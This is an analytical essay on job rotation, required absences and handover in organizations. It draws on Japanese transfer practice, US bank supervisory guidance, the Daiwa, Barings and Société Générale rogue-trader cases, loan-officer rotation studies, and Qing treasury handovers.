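Many other transfers do not require employees to move home. Sato, Hashimoto and Owan (2017), in *Gender Differences in Careers*, studied the personnel records of a manufacturer with about 6,000 permanent employees in Japan. Its college-educated staff changed department or site an average of 1.14 times every five years.

Moves between different kinds of work are rarer. In *Horizontal Transfer and Promotion*, Sasaki, Takii and Wan (2012) used a commercial directory to follow managers between nine functions, such as sales, accounting and research, from 1998 to 2005. In an average year, 11 percent of section managers and 17 percent of the more senior department directors changed function. Among section managers who became directors during the year, 33 percent did.

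Sasaki and colleagues explain this timing by the overlap in what people must learn for a new function and a new rank. If the planning department's work and a director's work each take six months to learn, but two months of the lessons are the same, making both changes at once takes ten months instead of twelve. A firm trying to prevent capture would instead move people after a set number of years with the same customers, even if no promotion was available.

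### Broader skills

The labour economist Kazuo Koike argued that experience of many jobs gives people the "intellectual skills" to deal with uncertainty. For example, when a machine starts making faulty parts, an operator who has also worked at the previous stage may recognise that the metal arrived too hard, while one who has only run that machine may have to call an engineer. Hirano, Uchida and Suzuki, in *Knowledge Combination and Value-Creation Mechanism under the Japanese-Style Career System*, note that most research on Japanese white-collar careers has followed this reasoning, in which wide experience builds intellectual skills and those skills raise efficiency.

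Masahiko Aoki, an economist who compared Japanese and American firms, applied a similar argument to the whole company. In his account, Japanese workshops solve many problems directly with each other instead of waiting for a manager to decide. This works only if people understand the neighbouring workshop's job, which rotation helps them learn. The company gives workshops this freedom but controls careers centrally.

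The personnel records only partly support the training argument. Employees who had moved between sites more often were more likely to be promoted, which fits the argument. But the link disappeared when Sato and colleagues compared the same employees over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability between people. The company seems to have moved employees who were already its ablest. In the same comparison, men's wages still rose with wider experience, which supports the training argument, but women's did not.

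Selection could also explain a pattern in a survey that Sobue cites. Of the companies surveyed, 42 percent said relocated employees performed better than similar colleagues who stayed, but companies with a larger share of relocated staff were more likely to see no difference. If a company moves nearly everyone, those who moved are no longer a select group.

### Finding out what people can do

A company that keeps an employee in accounts for ten years learns how good she is at accounts, but little about how she would do in sales. In a model by the economist Jaime Ortega, rotation has a greater advantage over specialisation when a firm knows less about its employees and about how profitable its activities are.

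Japanese firms have given themselves plenty of time to learn about employees before promoting some ahead of others. Maeura cites a survey, published in 1998, which found that graduates who joined together first differed in rank after nearly eight years in Japan, compared with less than four in the United States and Germany. At the manufacturer's rate of transfer, an employee in Japan would move once or twice in that time.

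Eriksson and Ortega (2006), in *The Adoption of Job Rotation*, used a survey of Danish firms and official records of their workforces to test three explanations for rotation: it trains employees, it helps the firm learn about them, or it relieves boredom. If rotation relieves boredom, for example, it should be most common where employees have little hope of promotion. Eriksson and Ortega rejected the boredom explanation and found support for the other two, especially the firm's learning about its employees.

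However, Eriksson and Ortega's 2003 draft, based on 1,605 firms, found only limited support for training and little for the firm's learning. Several of the underlying results differ too:

| Type of firm | 2003 draft | 2006 article |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more on training | Rotates more | Rotates more |
| Grows faster | Rotates more (hourly-paid staff) | Rotates more |
| Has staff with shorter service | No clear link | Rotates more |
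| Has fewer levels of hierarchy | Rotates less | Rotates more |
| Recruits nationwide | Local recruiters rotate more (hourly-paid staff) | Rotates more |

The two findings that stayed the same are weak evidence that what the firm learns about its employees matters most. The finding on training budgets suggests that employees' own learning matters, and the finding on growth fits both explanations, since a growing firm has many newcomers to train and to assess. The Danish results may also not apply to Japan. About a quarter of salaried staff left the Danish firms each year, so the firms had less time to use what they learned about people.

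### Loyalty to the department

Sectionalism means putting one's own department ahead of the firm. A sales department may promise delivery dates the factory can't meet, while the factory, to protect itself, exaggerates how long each order takes. Someone who has worked in both is harder to fool and may have friends in each.

In the JILPT survey, firms that transferred staff could give more than one reason for doing so. Two-thirds cited training, and 32.5 percent cited strengthening unity and cooperation within the organization. Only 10.3 percent cited preventing fraud and overly close ties with customers, the reason closest to preventing local capture.

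Sectionalism resembles local capture because in both cases an employee serves the people nearby instead of the firm. But in sectionalism those people are his colleagues, and the firm wants them to cooperate with other departments. Moving a salesman from the Osaka office to the Sendai office separates him from his customers but does not weaken his loyalty to the sales department. Moving him to the Osaka factory gives him a reason to consider the factory's interests, and if he stays in touch with his old colleagues, he can help the two departments cooperate.

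Unlike rotation meant to prevent capture, which breaks ties, rotation meant to reduce sectionalism works partly by adding them. In the JILPT survey, 86 percent of the 5,827 employees who had relocated said that transfers helped them build contacts.

### The ratchet effect

Rotation can also stop workers from hiding how productive their jobs are. If a firm bases next year's target on this year's output, a worker who does well faces a harder target next year, and so has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Ickes and Samuelson (1987) show in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations* that regular transfers can be part of the firm's best response.

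In this example, which uses invented numbers, a machine can make 120 units a year, but the firm thinks it can make only 100 and sets that as the first year's target. The worker earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target and loses the job if output falls below it. The worker would need 0.4 to make up for the effort of producing each unit above 100. The second year's target is the first year's output.

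| Output of a worker who stays for two years | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total gain | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, then 120 | 12 | −8 | 4 | 240 |
| 100, then 120 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 220 |

Full effort in the first year earns a bonus of 20 at a cost of 8. But the target then rises to 120, so the same effort earns no bonus in the second year. The worker does better by holding back until the final year. A worker who expects to stay ten years would hold back for the first nine.

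If the firm moves the worker after one year, the worker gains 12 by making 120 units and nothing by holding back. The successor inherits the higher target, and the worker's own next target depends on what someone else produced. The firm must pay the successor a basic salary high enough to make up for a target too high to earn a bonus.

Rotation also loses skill, because the new worker has less experience in the job. If the successor makes 110 units, and the firm adjusts the target to allow for the inexperience, output over the two years is 230, still more than the 220 without rotation. If the successor makes only 90, output is 210 and the firm should leave the first worker in place. Rotation could also fail if the same few people kept exchanging jobs, because they would all gain from agreeing to hide what the machines could do.

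Ickes and Samuelson had in mind organizations such as Soviet enterprises and the US military. The argument probably explains less about Japanese office workers, whose pay has traditionally depended more on seniority than on beating a yearly target. It fits sales staff with quotas better. The ratchet effect is also hard to measure. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that earlier tests could detect it where it did not exist.

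### What transfers cost

Each move to unfamiliar work makes an employee a beginner again, and someone who moves too often may never master any job. Only 5.6 percent of the relocated employees in the JILPT survey thought their company made many unnecessary transfers, but some of these complained that people had to leave just as they had got used to a job. Others said the company ignored relationships with customers and sales staff lost the groundwork they had done.

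Most Japanese managers stay in the same function from one year to the next, so the view that they are shallow generalists is exaggerated. But deep technical knowledge may not get them onto the board. Sasaki and colleagues found that directors of accounting departments were the most likely to join it, and directors of research departments the least likely.

Compulsory relocation is hard on families. In the JILPT survey, 86 percent of relocated employees said that transfers put a heavy burden on families, and 75 percent said they made it hard to care for relatives. Many employees leave their families behind, an arrangement called *tanshin funin*. In about two-thirds of firms with transfers inside Japan, at least half of the married employees on transfer were living apart from their families. Of the 710 employees who had asked to be excused from a move, 31 percent had to move and received no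 concession, while 29 percent were able to stay.

The system suited families in which the husband worked and the wife could follow him. Sobue reports that Japan had 11.1 million households with a full-time housewife in 1980 and 6.6 million in 2016, while two-income households rose from 6.1 million to 11.3 million. When one company transfers an employee, another company can now lose that employee's spouse. A third of the firms in the JILPT survey had lost permanent staff within three years because a spouse had to relocate.

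Some companies let employees opt out of relocation, but with lower pay or limited promotion. Sobue, a consultant, puts the usual pay premium for being available to move at 10 to 20 percent of monthly salary. A third of the JILPT firms that offered permanent jobs limited to one area barred employees in those jobs from management. These are large penalties if relocation teaches little that a local transfer would not. In another survey Sobue cites, 38.5 percent of relocated workers thought relocation had done more for their skills than a local transfer would have, and 35 percent saw no difference.

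Other employees quit when ordered to relocate. HRD's *Japanese employees resisting relocation requests* reports that, in a survey of 1,039 users of the recruitment company En Japan, 31 percent of the 231 who had received a relocation order resigned. People who use a recruitment service are more likely than others to have left a job, so the share among all employees is probably lower.

### Job-specific employment

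Under job-specific employment, a company hires someone for a defined job and bases pay on that job, so it is less free to move people. Some participants in NIRA's *Seeking to Realize Labor Mobility without Unemployment* (2023), a discussion between government, employers and labour, wanted to promote this system while watching its wider effects. Shiraki (2024) argues that decades of slow growth have weakened the old bargain, in which employees let the company control their careers in return for long-term security.

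More companies also let employees take second jobs. The share rose from 10.7 percent in 2018 to 52.3 percent in 2026, according to Washinmura's *Implementation Status of HR and Labor-Related Systems in Companies* (2026). An employee with a second job in the same city has one more reason to refuse a transfer.

But planned rotation continues. Hirano (2013), in *Human Resources Departments of Japanese Corporations*, surveyed 365 personnel managers and found that central control over personnel had changed little since 1975–1996. The engineering company Mitsui E&S has a rotation programme for graduates in their fifth to tenth years of service. It moved 25 percent of them in the 2023 financial year and 20 percent in 2024, and planned to move about 20 percent in 2025. At that rate, each graduate would move about once during those six years.

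Companies can also rotate staff without making them move house. Sobue thinks transfers within one site would probably prevent fraud as well as transfers to another city, and that extended leave could serve the same purpose.

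## Required absence in banks

Banks use required absences to catch employees such as a bookkeeper who hides a theft by moving money between accounts every morning. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), part of a manual for US bank examiners, anyone embezzling a large sum usually has to be present constantly to alter records and answer questions from customers and colleagues.

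If a customer calls about a missing deposit, the employee who stole it can apologise for a typing error. When that employee is on leave, a colleague who takes the call will look for the error and may find the theft.

### A false trade that has to be renewed

Traders can also hide losses in ways that need regular upkeep. In a hypothetical example, a trader has lost 10 million on shares and hides the loss by recording a false trade with another firm that appears to have made 10 million. The trade is due to settle after 30 days. On day 25, the bank will ask the other firm to confirm it, and the firm will reply that no such trade exists. So on day 24 the trader cancels it and enters a new one, which gives her another 24 days.

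If she goes on leave on day 16 without renewing the trade, the bank asks for confirmation on the tenth day of her absence, so a two-week holiday exposes her when a one-week holiday would not.

A careful trader would renew the trade on her last day at work. The result then depends on how long the new trade takes to settle:

| Time until the false trade settles | Day of absence when the bank asks for confirmation | After one week away | After two weeks away |
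|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 | Exposed | Exposed |
| 15 days | 10 | Hidden | Exposed |
| 30 days | 25 | Hidden | Hidden |

A two-week absence therefore reveals only false trades that settle within 19 days, unless her substitute checks trades that are not yet due. A substitute who phoned the other firm in a trade could expose her on the first day.

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, relied on this kind of delay. The bank's internal inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), found 947 false trades that concealed the risks and results of his real ones. Some had settlement dates far in the future. The bank did not confirm these trades until about five days before settlement, and he cancelled them before then. He also entered false accounting adjustments, which staff checked only at the end of the month. Three of those he made in November 2007 lasted one day each.

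### The Federal Reserve's conditions

In December 1996 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sent its supervisors a letter known as SR 96-37, citing recent trading losses caused by illegal activities. The attached guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), sets several conditions for an absence to work as a check:

| Condition | How a fraud could survive without it |
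|---|---|
| At least two consecutive weeks away | The employee could renew false entries between short holidays |
| Long enough for all pending transactions to clear | A false trade entered on the last day could outlast the absence |
| No remote access to systems | The employee could renew the trade from home |
| Colleagues do not carry out the employee's instructions | The employee could have a colleague renew it |
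| Someone else does the employee's daily work | Awkward questions could wait until the employee returned |
| Managers document any waiver and tell the internal auditors | Managers could quietly exempt a favourite |

The Federal Reserve gives the most weight to having someone else do the absent employee's daily work. According to the deposit insurer's manual, most or all of the benefit of the absence may be lost if nobody takes over.

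Under the guidance, each bank should identify its own sensitive positions. These include the jobs of people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and of anyone who can influence them. Traders and staff who handle wire transfers need particular attention, especially if they also help check records of their own transactions. Banks can meet the requirement through leave, a change of assignment or both. Small banks may rotate duties continuously instead, since they can struggle to spare someone for two weeks.

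SR 96-37 is supervisory guidance, not a statute, but bank examiners can still put pressure on a bank that ignores such a policy. DFPI's *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985), a letter from California's bank regulator, acknowledged that no state law required two weeks' leave. But the regulator considered the leave part of safe banking, told examiners to list violations, and warned that violations could lead to regulatory action.

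The Federal Reserve last revised the guidance in October 2025, when it removed references to reputational risk.

### Three rogue traders

Three well-known frauds show how much work concealment can take, though compulsory leave did not expose any of them.

| Trader and bank | Loss | Duration | Leave | What exposed the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshihide Iguchi, Daiwa | $1.1 billion | 1984–1995 | Unclear, but shareholders complained that the bank had no compulsory leave | His confession |
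| Nick Leeson, Barings | About $1.5 billion | 1992–1995 | Unclear | Losses too large for the bank to fund |
| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | €4.9 billion | 2005–2008 | He resisted taking it, and a manager raised this four times | A check on the bank's capital |

Iguchi worked at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank. He had handled back-office paperwork for eight years before he became a trader in 1984, and according to Time's *A Blown Billion* his first hidden loss was about $200,000. He also ran the department that held securities for the bank and its customers. In its charges against Daiwa, the Federal Reserve (1995) described how he sold some of those securities to cover his losses, then falsified records and lied to auditors.

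Regulators criticised the branch's controls in 1992 and 1993. Iguchi and other officials led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that he had probably kept control of custody and some of the trading. Iguchi revealed the fraud in 1995 in a written confession to Daiwa's president.

Daiwa's shareholders sued its directors in Osaka, partly because the bank had no system of compulsory holidays. According to Yamada's *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*, the court did not accept this as evidence of negligence, but found a more basic failure in how Daiwa checked its securities. Another bank, Bankers Trust, held the securities, but Daiwa's inspectors checked the balances through Iguchi's own department instead of asking Bankers Trust directly, so he could forge the statements. A direct check could have caught him even if he never took leave.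 Two weeks' leave might also have exposed him, but only if his substitute had dealt with Bankers Trust.

Leeson ran both trading and record-keeping at the Singapore office of Barings, a British bank. He hid losses in an account numbered 88888, which was meant for small trading errors. The Independent reported that he had told his staff to shred one copy of the account's paperwork and give him the other. At the end of the month, he had them make entries that brought the account's balance to zero or slightly above, and later reverse them.

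Staff could have followed some of these standing instructions while Leeson was on holiday. The Federal Reserve's later condition about instructions would therefore have had to be read broadly, to cover orders given before the leave as well as calls made during it. But a substitute who asked to see all the paperwork would have had a good chance of finding the account.

Barings, which collapsed on February 26, 1995, could have saved a great deal of money by discovering Leeson's unauthorized trading even a few weeks earlier. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that in early February, Leeson had recovered what he had lost since the start of the year. All his markets then moved against him, and most of the net losses came in the last two weeks of the month.

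Kerviel's case has the best evidence about leave. In February and November 2007, and in two annual appraisals, one of his managers formally raised his reluctance to take holidays. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the manager accepted this explanation. Kerviel also answered other people's questions about his trades. In May 2007, for example, control staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. The trade was false, but they did not verify his explanation.

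His undoing was a copy of his trades that he could not alter:

1. In early January 2008, he changed the other party in eight false trades from a subsidiary of the bank to an outside firm. The bank now appeared to be taking a huge risk with that firm.
2. On January 8, staff asked him about it. The same day, the accounting department received a copy of the data to work out how much capital the bank needed.
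3. On January 9, he cancelled the trades, and the staff who had questioned him considered the problem solved.
4. On January 15, the accounting department's calculation, based on the earlier data, showed the risk again. Kerviel gave several explanations and produced forged emails.
5. That weekend, colleagues checked with the firm he now named as the other party and discovered that the trade was false.

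The bank then sold his real position of €49 billion at a loss of €6.4 billion. He had also hidden a 2007 profit of €1.5 billion, which reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

Two weeks' leave might well have exposed Kerviel earlier, since someone else would have had to explain his trades. But turnover among his managers had also helped him. His direct manager left in January 2007, and nobody took over daily supervision for two and a half months. By late March, Kerviel had built a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. The next manager had no experience of running a trading desk and trusted traders to answer questions about their own work.

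These cases cannot show how often compulsory leave works. A fraud that a substitute discovers after six months is unlikely to become famous, so the best-known cases are mostly ones in which every check failed for years.

### What the fraud survey can show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects details of cases from its members. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In 27 percent of cases, the victim organization had job rotation or mandatory vacation. The table compares the median loss and duration of frauds with and without each of three controls, including this one.

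| Control | Loss with it | Loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

Losses were 49 percent lower in organizations with rotation or mandatory vacation, but introducing either would not necessarily halve a firm's losses. Losses were also 50 percent lower in organizations with a code of conduct, which seems unlikely to do as much as sending employees home and checking their work. More likely, well-run organizations tend to have several controls at once, so the lower losses associated with each control partly reflect the effects of the others.

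Size is a less convincing explanation and probably can't account for the gap alone. Among organizations with at least 100 employees, 32 percent had rotation or mandatory vacation, compared with 8 percent of smaller ones, but typical losses were nearly the same in the smallest organizations ($126,000) and the largest ($123,000).

The survey also includes only discovered frauds. If compulsory leave exposes large, old frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, it adds expensive cases to the group with the control and makes leave look less useful than it is. Any frauds that leave deters do not appear in the figures. Because the survey combines rotation with leave, it cannot show which matters more.

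A bank could test required leave properly by introducing it in some branches before others, in random order, and comparing what auditors later found in each group. Studies of replaced loan officers come closer to such a test than the survey does.

Refusing to take a vacation is a weak warning sign of fraud. ACFE found a typical loss of $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused, compared with $104,000 overall. But the survey covers only fraudsters, and plenty of honest employees also dislike taking time off. After Kerviel's fraud, Société Générale looked for other staff with suspicious patterns, including few absences. It examined 315 people and found nobody else using his methods.

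### Frauds that survive two weeks

Collusion can keep a fraud going while the person running it is away. Kerviel's trading assistant, who was supposed to provide a first check on him, entered almost 15 percent of the false trades. The bank's investigators suspected collusion but could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts. Whether or not the assistant knew what the trades were for, he could have entered them at Kerviel's request while Kerviel was on holiday.

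In the ACFE survey, frauds by three or more people typically cost $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person. Accomplices may be better at hiding a theft, or large thefts may need more people. Either way, a bank would do better to choose a substitute from another team than to let close colleagues cover for each other.

Other schemes need no upkeep. If a loan officer takes a bribe to approve a weak loan, the loan and the signature are real, and the file may look normal until the borrower stops paying. Corruption, which includes bribery and conflicts of interest, occurred in 45 percent of the ACFE cases. Much local capture also needs no upkeep, because an inspector who goes easy on a friend has no false entry to maintain. Required absence is therefore better at exposing hidden losses than at exposing divided loyalties.

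Managers may also exempt the people who most need checking. Kerviel's declared earnings made up more than half of his desk's total in 2007, and sending such a profitable trader home looks expensive. The exemption can be informal, with managers repeatedly accepting reasons to postpone a holiday. When a bank does not follow the two-week policy, the deposit insurer's manual recommends that the bank's board review the exceptions every year and make sure that other controls make up for them.

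## What successors find out: handover as a means of detection

A colleague who covers for someone on compulsory leave has about two weeks to notice anything wrong. A permanent successor has months, and will soon have to answer for whatever is in the files, so has a reason to report problems early. Officials who expect to be replaced therefore have a reason to disclose problems before their successors do.

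### Why a new officer speaks up

Suppose a loan officer takes over a firm's loan from a colleague and discovers in her second week that the firm is close to bankruptcy. If she reports this now, her managers will blame the colleague who made the loan and may think well of her for noticing, but if she waits two years, they will ask why she missed it.

The officer who made a loan has more to lose than his successor from reporting trouble with it, because he has to admit that he made a bad loan. In the model that Hertzberg and colleagues use, reporting bad news makes an officer look like a worse lender but a better observer. He hides it if the bank judges him more by how his loans turn out than by how quickly he spots trouble.

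This example uses invented numbers in a simple version of that model. Half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans are sound 70 percent of the time, and an unskilled officer's 30 percent. When a loan is bad, a skilled officer notices 65 percent of the time and an unskilled one 35 percent, so a successor of unknown skill has a 50 percent chance of noticing. The bank expects officers to report what they notice, and revises its opinion of them accordingly.

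| What the bank sees | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| He reports a bad loan | 44% |
| He reports nothing, and nobody replaces him | 52% |
| He reports nothing, and his successor finds a bad loan | 19% |
| He reports nothing, and his successor finds nothing | 59% |

An officer who knows of a bad loan and expects to stay does better to keep quiet, which gives him 52, than to confess, which gives him 44. If he expects a successor, keeping quiet gives him an even chance of 19 or 59, an average of 39, so he does better to confess. Exposure damages him so much because the bank concludes that he made a bad loan and then failed to notice it was bad. He still has a reason to wait until the change is close before confessing, because the borrower may recover.

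### The three-year rule in Argentina

Hertzberg and colleagues tested these predictions at the Argentine bank whose officers graded their own loans, using records of 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from December 1997 onwards. The bank recommended that an officer manage the same firm for at most three years. It applied this policy loosely, but 58 percent of the pairings that reached the 34th month ended within the next three months. The timing depended on when the officer had taken over the firm, so officers could anticipate it, and it did not depend on whether the firm was in trouble.

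Each month, the officers gave firms not in default a rating of 1, 2 or 3, with 1 the safest. If the ratings were informative, firms rated 2 should have defaulted more often over the next year than firms rated 1. The table shows how much more often they did, after allowing for the ratings that other banks gave the same firms at the same time.

| Time the officer had managed the firm | Extra risk of default for a firm rated 2 instead of 1 |
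|---|---|
| One year | 20 percentage points |
| Two years | 0 |
| Three years | 28 percentage points |

After two years, the difference between a rating of 1 and a rating of 2 gave the bank no information beyond what was in other banks' ratings. A year later, the difference was highly informative, mainly because officers had downgraded weak firms they had been rating too generously.

The same improvement appeared where the officer ended up keeping the firm, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. The bank also had a computer rating, based on financial statements and repayment records, that officers could not adjust. Its accuracy did not change as the three-year mark approached, which suggests that officers had kept gathering information throughout but had withheld some of it. The officers' ratings stopped improving once the likely date of the change had passed, so growing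 familiarity with the firms alone does not explain the improvement.

Hertzberg and colleagues followed the officers' careers, assuming that the bank gave more firms to officers it trusted. Officers who downgraded a firm in their third year of managing it went on to manage 15 percent fewer firms. Downgrading a firm in the first six months had no such effect. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the previous officer's loss was two to four times as large according to one passage in the study's 2008 draft, and four to five times according to another. Officers seem to have understood the risk, since downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the expected change of officer as in the six months after it.

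Officers in the oldest quarter, those over 38, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, and bad news did not significantly harm their careers. Their reputations were probably already settled.

As the three-year mark approached and officers' reports became more candid, the bank relied on them more in its decisions. Its lending rose by about 41 percent relative to what the same firms borrowed elsewhere, because it could now tell which firms were sound and was willing to lend them more.

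These officers seem to have been protecting themselves, not their borrowers. If they had been colluding with firms, a mid-relationship downgrade would have been a sign of honesty, and the bank should have rewarded it. Instead, the bank reduced the portfolios of officers who made one, so it was partly responsible for the concealment it was trying to end. The study cannot show what officers would have done without the rule. Some may have felt safer hiding a problem in the second year because they planned to admit it in the third.

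Since the threat worked even on officers who stayed, the bank could have moved fewer people. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest choosing at random who moves. This would keep officers candid, and the bank would lose less of what they know about borrowers.

### How likely exposure has to be

If an official's penalty is 1 for admitting bad news and *k* for being caught hiding it, the official does better to hide it whenever the chance of exposure is below 1/*k*. The Argentine estimates of *k* range from 2 to 5, so officers there should have confessed once that chance rose above a threshold between 20 and 50 percent.

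Exposure depends on three conditions:

- The records must allow the successor to find the problem.
- The successor must be willing to report it.
- The principal must be able to tell that the predecessor was to blame.

The chance of exposure is the product of the chances that each condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. If each is 80 percent, the chance of exposure is 51 percent, which is enough to make officials confess for any *k* of 2 or more. If each is 60 percent, the chance is 22 percent, and officials confess only if exposure harms them at least 4.6 times as much as admitting the problem. If any one condition fails completely, the chance of exposure is zero.

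### Crop loans that fall due under someone else

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examines 43,771 crop loans from 14 rural branches of a state-owned Indian bank between 2005 and 2012. Records were thin, as the borrowers were small farmers who had no accounts or tax returns to show a lender. Each branch's only loan officer was its manager, who met applicants in person and relied on soft information, such as whether a farmer was honest or had relatives who would help after a bad harvest.

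Every loan was due in a single payment after twelve months, and managers usually moved after about three years. A manager who made a loan in the 30th month of a posting could therefore expect a successor to collect it. If the farmer did not pay, the bank could not tell whether the first manager had chosen the borrower badly or the second had failed to follow up.

Suppose a manager must put in effort worth 6 to visit a farm, and the visit avoids an expected penalty of 10. A manager who will handle the loan to the end makes the visit. If the bank splits the blame for a default equally between two managers, the visit spares each of them an expected penalty of only 5, so neither makes it.

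The results fit this reasoning. After adjusting for the manager's time in the post and other factors, loans that passed from one manager to another were 42 to 48 percentage points more likely to default than others. Defaults were common overall, with 63 percent of all loans missing their due date, but only 27 percent stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as non-performing.

Comparing loans by when the manager made them gives smaller effects. Loans from the last six months of a manager's expected term were 10 percentage points more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans from the last month were 22 points more likely. These figures probably understate the problem, because many of the earlier loans also fell due under a successor.

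New managers' ignorance of local borrowers could produce the same pattern. But some managers stayed longer than planned and collected loans they had expected to hand over. These loans were also about 15 percentage points more likely to default than loans the same managers had always expected to collect. No successor was involved, so the managers had probably taken less care when making these loans. Bhowal and colleagues also found that defaults rose the longer a successor had been in charge of an inherited loan. They treat this only as a suggestion that successors neglected such loans too.

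Near the end of their terms, the managers took less care over the part of the lending decision that left no record, but they became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before. The bank recorded past defaults, so a successor could check them.

Successors seem to have distrusted the loans they inherited, which hurt some reliable farmers. After repaying a loan that had passed to a successor, a farmer waited roughly 33 to 40 days longer for the next one. A delay that long could easily make a farmer miss the planting season.

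### A bad loan or an unfamiliar borrower?

When a successor turns away a predecessor's client, other lenders' decisions can help show whether the loan was bad or the borrower was just unfamiliar. Drexler and Schoar looked at these decisions in Chile and compared officers who left for different reasons. In an average month, a client had a 6 percent chance of getting a new loan from the bank and a 4 percent chance of missing a payment. The last two columns show how these chances changed, in percentage points.

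| Reason for leaving | Time to brief a replacement | Reason to brief one well | New loan | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden illness | None | Yes | −1.19 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | Months | Yes | −1.03 | +0.76 |
| Resignation | A few weeks | Yes | Little change | +1.16 |
| Dismissal | Possibly some | No | −1.77 | +0.92 |

Clients of dismissed officers lost the most credit from the bank, and other banks did not lend them significantly more. When an officer fell ill, clients became about 2 percentage points more likely to get a loan elsewhere. Outside lenders thus seem to have shared the replacements' doubts about the clients of dismissed officers but not about those of sick officers.

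Only 26 officers in the study were dismissed, and defaults among their clients had begun to rise in the month before they left. The bank had probably noticed some of the bad loans before any successor looked at them.

In the month before loan officers went on maternity leave, their clients applied for more loans, and the officers seem to have arranged credit for them in advance. This may have been a sensible way to spare good borrowers a gap in credit, but an officer with something to hide could do the same to get around a replacement.

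A change of officer can also produce evidence in the predecessor's favour. *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes* (Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, 2016) studies a large state-owned bank in India that rotated its branch heads partly to prevent nepotism. The data cover about 2.9 million borrowers between 1999 and 2005. Branch heads stayed for about two years on average and never worked in their home towns. As they moved, the same borrowers sometimes had a branch head of their own religion or caste and sometimes did not.

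When the branch head came from the same group, new lending to that group rose by 6.5 percent and the number of people receiving loans by 5.7 percent. These borrowers were also 0.6 percentage points less likely to fall behind on payments, compared with an average of 8.6 percent, and had to put up less collateral. Their better repayment suggests that the extra lending was not simply favouritism.

The branch head could have produced that record by lending weak borrowers more money to repay their old loans. If so, defaults should have surged when someone from another group took over and stopped the practice. They did not, and the better repayment continued. Chinese auditors went easy on their home towns, but these branch heads seem to have used their shared background with borrowers to judge them more accurately. Fisman and colleagues could not rule out favouritism that did not hurt a branch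 head's own results.

For three years after officers left a branch, this bank also typically held them responsible for the loans they had approved. That makes it harder for an officer to escape blame for a careless loan by passing it to a successor, although the study does not test how much difference the rule made. The rule could be unfair, because a good loan may fail if the successor neglects it.

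### Qing magistrates who accepted the accounts

When a Qing magistrate took over a county, he was supposed to certify the treasury he received. Lists from Ba county show that the procedure, called *jiaodai* or office transfer, also covered buildings, city walls, post horses, lifeboats, prisoners and pending lawsuits. The new magistrate could check much of this simply by weighing the treasury's silver and counting the horses.

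The historian Maura Dykstra argues in *Uncertainty in the Empire of Routine* (2022) that these transfers worked as audits, which helped provincial officials supervise the counties from the eighteenth century onwards. Zhou (2024), in *An extended review of Maura Dykstra, Uncertainty in the Empire of Routine*, reexamined the five Ba county files behind this argument and reached a different conclusion. Three were letters to the incoming official, and only two went to a superior. One of those two, from 1850, covers several transfers between circuit intendants going back to 1835. These intendants supervised the county's finances. The file gives the number of post horses but leaves out taxes, buildings and construction projects.

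Other officials described unfinished transfers. Huang Liuhong, who became magistrate of Tancheng in the late seventeenth century, found that his last four predecessors had not carried out a transfer in more than ten years. In the 1850s Zhang Jixin took charge of Gansu province's finances and counted two or three hundred unfinished transfers. Du Fengzhi recorded in his diary that he had privately received 1,200 taels of silver from his predecessor during a transfer. Zhou concludes that officials used the procedure to settle money matters among themselves and used the paperwork to hide the real terms. A few examples spread over two centuries cannot show how common this was, and Zhou accepts that historians still know little about it.

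The state of the treasuries is stronger evidence that successors let shortages pass. *The Magistrate's Tael* (Zelin 1984) describes what investigators found in the 1720s, after the Yongzheng emperor came to power. Local treasuries in Shandong were short by more than 600,000 taels. Shanxi was short by a similar amount in old deficits alone, for which the officials responsible were dead or could not be identified. Some granaries existed only in the accounts. Some of the missing taxes were ten or more years overdue. Most magistrates stayed less than three years, so these debts had probably passed through several handovers.

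A new magistrate had several reasons to accept a false account. His predecessor might pay him, or might have been promoted to a post with the power to harm him. He would also have to hand over his own accounts before long, and could hope for the same treatment. Once he had certified the treasury, he too had to hide the shortage from his successor, so each handover could add another official to the cover-up.

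New magistrates may also have sympathized with their predecessors. According to Zelin, the government demanded honest accounts from counties but didn't give them enough money to run on. A magistrate who found silver missing may have known that his predecessor had spent it on the county's ordinary business and that he would soon have to do the same.

The Argentine bank avoided part of this problem by not blaming officers for bad news they reported in their first six months. A principal could make such a period official, giving successors a fixed time to report old problems without penalty and then holding them responsible for anything they had not reported. This would make blame easier to divide, but the period has to be long enough for a newcomer to examine everything.

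### Residents and audit partners

A principal can also learn about an official's conduct from the people he governed. The Spanish crown held an inquiry called a *residencia* at the end of a colonial official's term, in which a judge heard complaints from residents. Such an inquiry can uncover abuses that never appeared in the accounts. It is better suited to detecting extortion than local capture, because victims of extortion have good reason to complain. Residents who benefited from an official's favours have no such reason, and those who lost out may not know about the favours.

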